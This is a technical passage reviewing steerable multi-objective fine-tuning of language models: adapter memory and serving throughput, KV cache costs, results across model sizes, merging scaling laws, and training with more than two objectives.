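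Conversations also take up GPU memory. For every token, the model stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps this cache in the same pool of memory as the adapters, since both consist of vectors of the same length. In each layer of Llama-7B, a rank-8 adapter on the four attention matrices has 64 such vectors. The cache holds as many for 32 tokens, so adding a specialist takes about as much memory as a sentence or two of one user's conversation.

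### What the steerable models store

LambdaMix, with one adapter per objective, stores 13.2 million parameters on the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.1 million for five specialists. Prompt conditioning stores 6.6 million and HoE 19.9 million. LambdaMix saves 40 MB over the specialists, or 0.2% of the base model. Storing the base model in 8 bits instead of 16 saves far more. Tran and Yu report that this reduces the same model from 16.7 to 10.2 GiB, which frees enough memory for about 500 of these adapters.

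CLP needs much more memory because it copies whole layers. Wang and colleagues give its parameter count as

m|S| + |rest|,

where m is the number of objectives, |S| is the size of the part that CLP copies and |rest| is the size of everything else. With three objectives and a 7-billion-parameter model, full CLP takes 42 GB, which is 28 GB more than the model alone. Wang and colleagues put the overhead of attention-only CLP at 20% of the full version's, or 5.6 GB in this example. The share depends on the architecture. Attention matrices make up almost a third of Llama-7B, so the overhead there would be closer to 9 GB. Three adapters of the kind LambdaMix uses would take 40 MB.

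The formula counts stored parameters, but serving can take more memory than storage because each weighting needs its own blend of the copies. Keeping eleven weightings ready at once with full CLP would require eleven blended models in GPU memory, or 154 GB, the same as eleven full specialists. The same is true of a rewarded soup made from fully fine-tuned experts.

### Sharing a batch

A language model answers a request in two stages:

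1. It processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the KV cache.
2. It generates the response one token at a time, with another pass through every layer for each token.

In the second stage, the GPU spends more time reading weights from memory than calculating with them. Serving engines compensate by batching requests, so that they read each weight matrix once and apply it to the current token of many requests.

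An engine can batch requests together only if they use the same model weights. An operator can merge an adapter into the base model by adding the adapter's update BA to the base weights W0, which adds no work per token because the model stays the same size. But requests with 60/40 and 70/30 weightings then need different matrices. If 220 users are spread evenly over eleven weightings, the engine has to run eleven batches of 20 instead of one batch of 220, and it reads a full set of model weights for each.

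Keeping the adapters separate avoids this. For an input x, the layer computes

W0 x + B(Ax).

All requests use the same W0, so the compute-heavy product W0 x can be batched, and each request adds its own small correction. An ordinary batched multiplication can't apply a different A and B to each request. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), early systems ran a separate GPU program, or kernel, for every request, which lost most of the benefit of batching. *Punica* (2023) introduced a kernel that groups requests by adapter and processes all the groups together. Adding another specialist then requires loading only its A and B, because the base model is already in memory.

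Keeping adapters separate also avoids a rounding problem when the base model uses 8-bit or 4-bit weights. These formats can represent only widely spaced values, and merging rounds each updated weight to the nearest one. If the available values are 0.10 and 0.11, an update of 0.004 to a weight of 0.10 disappears. Tran and Yu warn that merging can erase small fine-tunes in this way. Steerable models could be particularly affected, because two neighbouring weightings differ by only a fraction of the update, and rounding may remove much of that difference.

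### Measured throughput

Sheng and colleagues compared separate adapters with merged copies on Llama-7B, using one 80 GB A100. The table shows requests completed per second. The third method in it keeps one model and swaps adapters between batches.

| Fine-tuned versions | Separate adapters (S-LoRA) | Merged copies (vLLM) | Swapped adapters (PEFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
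| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

Five merged copies take about 70 GB, which leaves little room for the KV cache and forces the engine to use small batches. The PEFT server also lacked modern batching and memory management, so swapping alone doesn't explain its low throughput. With only two versions of a 13-billion-parameter model, merged copies handled 3.83 requests per second, much closer to S-LoRA's 4.49. In another test, merging was faster than keeping adapters separate when there was only one, but slower when there were more than two because of the time spent switching. An operator who offers one or two settings has little reason to keep adapters separate.

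S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. It keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that current requests need, so beyond a certain point, adding more adapters doesn't increase the number in each batch.

In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 256 requests at a time on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used serving engine. Raising the number of distinct adapters in a batch from 8 to 128 increased the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 35.7 to 80.0 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Serving cost therefore depends more on how many weightings people are using at once than on how many the operator stores. Eleven specialists are near the low end of this range, but hundreds of personal weightings in use at once could more than double the time per token.

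Much of that slowdown came from the software. For every adapter, vLLM reserved enough GPU work for the whole batch. With a batch of 256 requests and blocks of 16, an adapter serving ten requests needed one block and received sixteen. When Li and colleagues matched the reserved work to the actual requests, throughput with 128 adapters rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, with every adapter still in use for the whole response. Their full system also switched some adapters off partway through a response and let the base model finish. This raised the speedup to 2.6 to 3.0 times and reduced task accuracy by an average of 2.9%. The tasks were math, database queries, and medical and science questions, so the results don't show whether a response that begins under a harmlessness adapter stays harmless when the base model completes it.

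Even one separate adapter slows a model down. Tran and Yu measured a single request on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that an adapter of rank 64 added 16% to the response time with a 16-bit base, 26% with an 8-bit base and 43% with a 4-bit base. The engine runs the adapter as a chain of small kernels, which take the same time however fast the base model is. Reducing the rank saves memory but little time. On an H200, the first adapter step, Ax, took only 8% longer at rank 128 than at rank 16.

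EpiLoRA avoids most of this delay by computing Ax while the GPU is still reading the base weights. On an H100, it reduced the time the adapter adds from 42% of a layer's time to 6%. The gain was smaller with 32 adapters in use, when throughput was 5 to 9% higher than vLLM's on most of the GPU and model combinations Tran and Yu tested. In a separate measurement on an L40S, a cheaper GPU, the SGLang engine produced 1,803 tokens per second with 32 adapters and 3,179 without any.

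Tran and Yu used random adapters for most of these tests because speed depends only on an adapter's shape. The results should therefore apply to adapters trained for helpfulness or harmlessness if they have similar ranks and cover the same layers. The relative overhead should be lower for larger models, since the base model's matrices grow with the square of the model's width, while the adapters grow only in proportion to it.

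When a collection of adapters is too large for GPU memory, the engine has to fetch some from main memory, which adds a delay. Sheng and colleagues reduce this delay by loading the adapters for the next batch of queued requests in advance, and Chameleon caches adapters on the GPU. *PLoRA* (2026) proposes special memory hardware instead. With 1,000 adapters on one H100, its time per token averaged 6.6 times lower than S-LoRA's. Adapters of 13 MB are small enough that an operator could keep all 1,000 on the GPU.

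### Many weightings with two adapters

LambdaMix could avoid most of the cost of having many distinct adapters in a batch. With two objectives, its layers compute

W0 x + (a/r)(w1 B1(A1 x) + w2 B2(A2 x)).

Every request uses the same two adapters, and only the weights w1 and w2 differ. The engine could compute A1 x and A2 x for the whole batch, then multiply each request's results by that user's weights before applying B1 and B2. A batch with 100 different weightings would then need two adapters instead of 100. Panacea could work the same way with its single adapter, and so could a rewarded soup that blends the updates of two adapters.

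This needs a small change to the serving software, because the kernels that Li and colleagues describe in *LoRazor* apply one scaling factor per adapter and LambdaMix needs one per request. Without that change, an operator could store a combined rank-16 adapter for each weighting, but the engine would again treat them as 100 separate adapters. Karouzos and Aletras report no serving speeds, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

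The same rearrangement works for CLP, but it adds much more computation. Because (w1 W1 + w2 W2)x equals w1 W1 x + w2 W2 x, an engine can keep the copied matrices separate and blend their outputs. All weightings can then share a batch, and the operator needs one copy per objective instead of one blend per weighting. But with two objectives, each copied layer needs two full-size multiplications, which roughly doubles the work for full CLP.

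If all users get the same weighting, the operator can merge LambdaMix's blend into the base model, which removes the adapter cost. HoE can't do this because its blend also depends on the text, so it has to run its routers and adapters for every token. In most services, many users probably keep the default weighting while others change it. dLoRA, a system that switches between merged and separate adapters as demand changes, would suit such a service.

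### A weighting in the prompt

A prompt-conditioned model is the easiest to serve. Every request uses the same parameters, so the operator can merge the adapter and batch requests with different weightings together at the base model's speed. On the L40S, throughput would be about 1.8 times that of 32 separate adapters, before counting the extra text in the prompt. This throughput gain is a better argument for steerability than the memory saving, but it applies only if the model follows the stated weighting well enough.

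Wang and colleagues note that a weighting in the prompt uses part of the context, the limited amount of text a model can take in. The sentence stating the weighting in Karouzos and Aletras's prompt-conditioned baseline is roughly 30 tokens long. On Llama-7B, those tokens would take about 16 MB of KV cache, nearly as much as a rank-8 adapter. If the sentence comes at the end of the prompt, each request needs its own copy, and 256 simultaneous requests would use about 4 GB for their weightings.

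The weighting's position in the prompt affects how much of the KV cache can be reused. Many requests to a service begin with the same long instructions, which an engine can process once and cache. Each token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so reuse stops at the first difference between two prompts. If the weighting comes first, as in Wang and colleagues' version, changing it from 80/20 to 70/30 means processing all the following text again. Karouzos and Aletras put the weighting after the user's question, so everything before it can be reused.

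Adapters and blended parameters change the keys and values throughout the text, so a cache computed at 60/40 can't be reused at 70/30. Llama-7B's cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or about 1 GB for 2,000 tokens of shared instructions. Eleven weightings would need eleven versions of that cache, or 11.5 GB, while the eleven adapters take less than 0.2 GB. Many newer models store less per token, which reduces the total but not the number of versions. For a service with long shared instructions and many weightings, the duplicated cache could matter more than the differences in stored parameters.

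### Combining outputs at each token

An operator can run several models side by side and combine their probabilities for each new token, instead of blending their parameters. This takes one forward pass per model per token, which is why Wang and colleagues found that DeRA nearly doubled generation time. With two objectives, *MATO* needs at least three passes. Each pass keeps its own KV cache. If the models are adapters on a shared base, the operator can store the base once and put a copy of each request for every adapter in the same batch. With two objectives, a batch of 256 then serves only 128 users.

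## Effect of model size and number of objectives

Most of the comparisons so far used a single model size and two objectives. At larger model sizes, the performance gap between steerable and specialist models might shrink, and so might the extra memory and compute relative to model size. This relative overhead is easier to work out than the performance gap because much of it can be calculated.

Adapters grow more slowly than the matrices they modify, so the storage needed for LambdaMix, or for any set of small adapters, shrinks relative to the model as models grow. Doubling the width of a square matrix halves the size of its adapter relative to the matrix. Full CLP stores full copies, so with three objectives it needs three times the storage of the original model at any model size.

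Scoring every response on every objective can also take a smaller share of the computation as the trained model grows. In their helpfulness and harmlessness experiments, Karouzos and Aletras used two 7-billion-parameter reward models, whatever the size of the model being trained. If training takes about four passes through the model for each response, scoring accounts for roughly 47% of the computation with a 4-billion-parameter model and 11% with a 27-billion-parameter one. The share would fall less if the developer also enlarged the reward models.

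None of these studies measured how the extra training that a steerable model needs changes with size.

### Early results with T5

The first size comparison for CLP, by Wang and colleagues in 2024, used small T5 models. They ran most of their experiments on a model with 220 million parameters, then repeated some at 60 million and 770 million. Full and attention-only CLP beat rewarded soups at both additional sizes and still produced well-spread fronts. The prompt-conditioned model's outcomes collapsed to a single point at 60 million parameters but spread out much better at 770 million, so Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to steer by prompt.

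They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. Full and attention-only CLP again outperformed the other methods over most of the front. The final-layer version still collapsed to a small region, so the larger model did not make up for conditioning only the last layer.

Without specialists for mixed weightings, these experiments can't show whether the gap to the specialist changes with size.

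### LambdaMix on four models

Karouzos and Aletras trained specialists at several sizes. The table shows hypervolume on their math task, where the objectives are a correct answer and compliance with formatting instructions. DARE is a merging method that drops most of each expert's changes at random and scales up the rest before averaging.

| Model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix without per-objective standardization | Strongest other method | Untrained model |
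|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | 0.7372 | 0.5986 (DARE) | 0.4896 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5136 | 0.5581 (HoE) | 0.1169 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8099 | 0.7587 | 0.6947 (GRPO specialists) | 0.4657 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | 0.8978 | 0.8299 (GDPO specialists) | 0.4788 |

LambdaMix's hypervolume lead over the strongest other method is 0.057 at 4 billion parameters, 0.115 at 9 billion and 0.060 at 27 billion, but at 7 billion it scores below that method. Part of the drop between 9 and 27 billion is a ceiling effect, because hypervolume cannot exceed 1 on this task. The lead covers 14% of the distance from the strongest other method's score to 1 at 4 billion parameters, 38% at 9 billion and 35% at 27 billion.

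The largest lead also shifts from 9 billion to 4 billion parameters when training does not standardize each objective separately. A real effect of model size should not depend on one training setting in this way.

The four models also differ in more than size. They come from two families, and the three Qwen models belong to different generations. The Olmo checkpoint appears to be the pretrained model without instruction training, which would explain why it starts so far behind. Karouzos and Aletras also attached adapters to more kinds of layers in the two largest models. They used the same learning rate throughout, although the best rate may differ between models. They report one run per setting. A proper test of scaling would use several sizes from one family, tune the training settings for each and repeat the runs.

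### The average gap

Karouzos and Aletras also report each method's average weighted score over the weightings tested. Subtracting a steerable model's average from the GDPO specialists' average gives a rough average gap, which hypervolume doesn't measure. A positive gap means that the steerable model scores lower. "Safety" here means the helpfulness and harmlessness task, with scores rescaled as for hypervolume, and the merged models are linear averages of two GDPO specialists.

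| Model | LambdaMix, math | Merged, math | Prompted, math | LambdaMix, safety | Merged, safety | Prompted, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.030 | 0.002 | 0.038 | −0.024 | 0.003 | −0.006 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −0.059 | 0.017 | −0.005 | −0.155 | −0.090 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.081 | 0.002 | 0.059 | −0.049 | 0.004 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −0.006 | 0.039 | 0.146 | −0.041 | 0.003 | −0.009 |

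The averages slightly favor the specialists because weighted scores tend to be highest at the corners, where all the weight is on one objective. Two of the specialists' five weightings are corners, compared with two of eleven for the steerable models. On the math task at 27 billion parameters, the advantage is about 0.01 if the corner specialists score about 0.96, as LambdaMix does at the corners. The merged Olmo model's safety figure is unreliable because the published numbers for its experts conflict.

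These results don't show the gap between steerable models and specialists shrinking with model size. On the safety task, merging performs about as well as the specialists on all three Qwen models. On the math task, all three steerable methods do worst relative to the specialists at 27 billion parameters, where LambdaMix's lead almost disappears and prompt conditioning falls 0.146 behind.

Better specialists probably explain much of this change. After the same 500 updates, the GDPO specialists' hypervolume on the math task exceeded the untrained model's by 0.10 at 4 billion parameters, 0.21 at 9 billion and 0.35 at 27 billion. This fits the earlier suspicion that LambdaMix's advantage on smaller models came partly from under-trained specialists. If so, a table like this one combines trends in how well steerable models handle many weightings and in how close the specialists come to their own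 best performance.

The results also give little evidence that increasing model size is enough to make prompt conditioning work. On the safety task, the harmlessness span of prompt conditioning grew from 0.15 at 4 billion parameters to 0.38 at 9 billion and 1.21 at 27 billion. But its helpfulness span went from 0.48 to 0.30 to 0.42 across the same sizes, and its accuracy span on the math task was only 0.07 at 27 billion parameters. The specialists of that size had an accuracy span of 0.75, so a much wider span was possible on the math task.

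On the comment-rewriting task, Karouzos and Aletras tested only the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models. LambdaMix nearly matched the GDPO specialists at both sizes, while merging went from 0.009 ahead of them at 9 billion to 0.024 behind at 27 billion. That change may be noise, since there were 111 test comments and one run each.

### A scaling law for merging

Larger studies of model size exist for merging, but they measure something other than reward trade-offs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained experts in nine domains, including algebra, physics and code, for Qwen2.5 models at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They evaluated 10,866 merged models and fitted the average loss with

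L = L* + B/P^β + A/(P^γ (k + b)),

where P is the number of parameters and k is the number of experts merged (not the compute ratio used earlier for training cost). The other symbols are fitted constants. The loss is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token in a text.

The first two terms set a floor that falls as the model grows. The last term shrinks roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of experts. With b = 0, going from one expert to two cuts this term in half, while going from eight to nine cuts it by just over 1% of its one-expert value. In the measurements, five experts gave about 85% of the improvement seen between one expert and nine, and six gave 90%. The formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the fitted data and also worked well on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

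The 1/k comes from averaging. Each expert's change to the base model has a part it shares with the other experts and a part unique to it. Averaging k experts equally keeps the shared part and reduces the variance of the unique parts in proportion to 1/k. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the average, the extra loss from the unique parts falls at the same rate.

For each k, the researchers averaged the loss over many subsets of k experts drawn from the same nine. Under a quadratic loss, the average over random subsets of any fixed pool would follow a 1/k curve, whether the merge of the full pool was good or bad. The close fit is therefore weak evidence about how compatible the experts are.

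The falling loss also doesn't mean that adding objectives improves a steerable model. When Wang, Gu and colleagues evaluated merged models across domains, they used all nine domains even if the merge contained only one expert, so adding experts covered more of a fixed test. In a steerable model, by contrast, each added objective is also one more thing to evaluate. In the single-domain tests, the average for k = 1 includes eight experts trained on other domains, so a merge can improve on that average without getting closer to the specialist for the domain being tested.

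Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge. With nine experts merged, the average loss fell by 42%, from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. But larger language models have lower cross-entropy even without merging, so this drop does not show that merged models get closer to specialists. The tail, which better measures disagreement between experts, stayed flat or shrank only slightly as model size increased.

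They also found that merged models approached the performance of models trained jointly on several domains. These jointly trained models play a role similar to a specialist for equal weights. The differences between merging methods also became small, with losses within about 2% of each other at 32 billion parameters and eight experts. They note that this agrees with a 2024 study by Yadav and colleagues.

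In the LambdaMix experiments, the differences between merging methods narrowed with model size on two of the three tasks. Among four ways of merging the two corner experts, the range in hypervolume fell from 0.008 at 4 billion parameters to 0.001 at 27 billion on the safety task, and from 0.017 at 9 billion to 0.009 at 27 billion on the rewriting task. On the math task, it was about 0.02 at both 4 and 27 billion. A developer with a large model may therefore still need to choose the merging method carefully when there are only two experts. Wang, Gu and colleagues merged all experts with equal weights, so their law has no term for the weighting a user requests. They also found that benchmark scores can level off before cross-entropy does, after about three experts on the Llama models, so the law doesn't predict task performance exactly even within their own domains.

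### Does interference fade with size?

Multilingual training offers the best evidence on this, because researchers have varied size there while holding much else fixed. In the translation experiments of Shaham and colleagues, severe interference at 11 and 44 million parameters had disappeared by 176 million. Other work points to a gradual decline. According to Wang, Gu and colleagues, Fernandes and colleagues found in 2023 that the share of each language in the training data changes the multiplier in a translation model's scaling law but not the exponent. In simplified form, the loss for one language is

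L = L∞ + C/P^α,

where C is larger when the language shares the model with others and α stays the same.

The difference in loss between a shared model and a single-language model then shrinks as P grows, but it remains a constant share of the loss above L∞. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the difference. Equivalently, a shared model of any size performs like a single-language model with a fixed fraction of its parameters.

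The formula fitted by Longpre and colleagues has the same property. Serving four times as many languages multiplies its capacity term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, at every model size. The term shrinks as models grow, so the 16% increase becomes smaller in absolute terms.

If steerable models followed the same rule, the part of their gap caused by limited capacity would shrink with size but not quite disappear. However, a larger model may not fix training problems, and the prompt-conditioned model's result on the math task seems to reflect such a problem. LambdaMix used the same 27-billion-parameter network and the same number of training responses, but it reached a hypervolume of 0.89, compared with 0.57 for prompt conditioning.

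The comparison with languages is also weaker when only a few adapters are trained to make the model steerable, because a larger base model has more capacity but its adapters grow more slowly. A small difference in cross-entropy can also come with a large difference in reward, since changing a few words can turn an answer into a refusal.

### More than two objectives

LambdaMix has results for only two objectives, and Karouzos and Aletras leave further objectives to future work. The three-objective tests of CLP, MOC and MAESTRO described earlier did not include any specialists for mixtures of three objectives.

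Li and colleagues report HoE handling at most five objectives at once, all from HelpSteer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The 16 objectives they advertise are the total across their experiments. With the five HelpSteer objectives, HoE had the highest average score, and on every objective it beat rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a method that combines the experts' predictions.

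Tsoi and Dönmez found that correctness and coherence usually improve along with helpfulness, so the five objectives compete less than their number suggests. The choice may be closer to one among good, complex and long answers. A high average also doesn't show that users can steer among the five objectives, because a model that ignored the weighting could achieve one.

Li and colleagues' test with three objectives is more informative about specialists. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they compared HoE with eleven other methods on two datasets that none of the models had trained on. They weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humor alone, in pairs and all together, which gave 14 comparisons across the two datasets. HoE came first in 11, and PAD, which adjusts the choice of each token during generation, was slightly ahead in the other three. The specialists trained with MORLHF and MODPO never came first.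 However, a specialist's training gives it less of an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, and only two of the comparisons involved all three objectives.

Hypervolumes from experiments with different numbers of objectives are hard to compare. MOC's hypervolume was much higher with three objectives than with two, but the first is a volume and the second an area. When each objective is scored from 0 to 1, hypervolume falls as objectives are added, even if the score on each stays the same. An outcome of 0.8 on every objective has a hypervolume of 0.64 with two objectives, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five.

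Each additional objective makes the training signal less clear. If M objectives are unrelated, standardized and equally weighted, the correlation between any one of them and the combined score is 1/√M, or 0.71 for two objectives and 0.45 for five. The number of responses needed for the same progress on each objective grows roughly in proportion to M. A specialist trained for equal weights has the same difficulty, so this lowers scores without necessarily widening the gap between the specialist and a steerable model. When Liang and colleagues went from two preference vectors to four, both original scores fell, but they had no specialist for the four objectives, so their results don't show how much of the loss was avoidable.

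MOC limits the extra training computation for each objective by balancing only two terms, however many objectives there are. Its approximation needs no additional backward passes, whereas directly combining the gradients of M objectives and a penalty would take M + 1 backward passes per update. He et al. used MOC to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. A model with more weightings to learn may still need longer training.

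Adding objectives to HoE requires more experts, though the existing ones don't need retraining. Li and colleagues' three-objective example has an adapter for each objective, one for all three together, and a router for each pair. Covering every equal-weight combination of objectives this way would take 31 adapters and routers for five objectives, compared with seven for three. The routers are small, but Li and colleagues recommend adapters of rank 256, compared with rank 8 for LambdaMix. On all the linear layers of Llama-2-7B, one such adapter takes about 1.3 GB, so five would add 6.4 GB to a 14 GB model. In their ablation, each extra adapter improved the Pareto front less than the one before.

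When training draws weightings uniformly, extreme weightings quickly become rare as objectives are added. With M objectives, the chance that a given objective receives more than 90% of the weight is 0.1^(M−1), which is 10% for two objectives, 1% for three and 0.01% for five. In a run of 30,000 steps, the model would train near a given corner, where one objective has more than 90% of the weight, about 3,000 times with two objectives but only about three times with five. A developer can sample the corners more often, but the model then trains less on mixtures. If LambdaMix's schedule kept one target for each corner, one for equal weights and one random weighting, each corner would get a seventh of the targets with five objectives, compared with a quarter with two. None of the fixed targets would match a user who cared about only two of the five objectives.

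The problem would be worse if each objective represented a group of people. With ten groups and uniform sampling, a given group would receive more than half the weight in only one draw in 512. The largest experiment here had five objectives, several of which largely agreed with one another.
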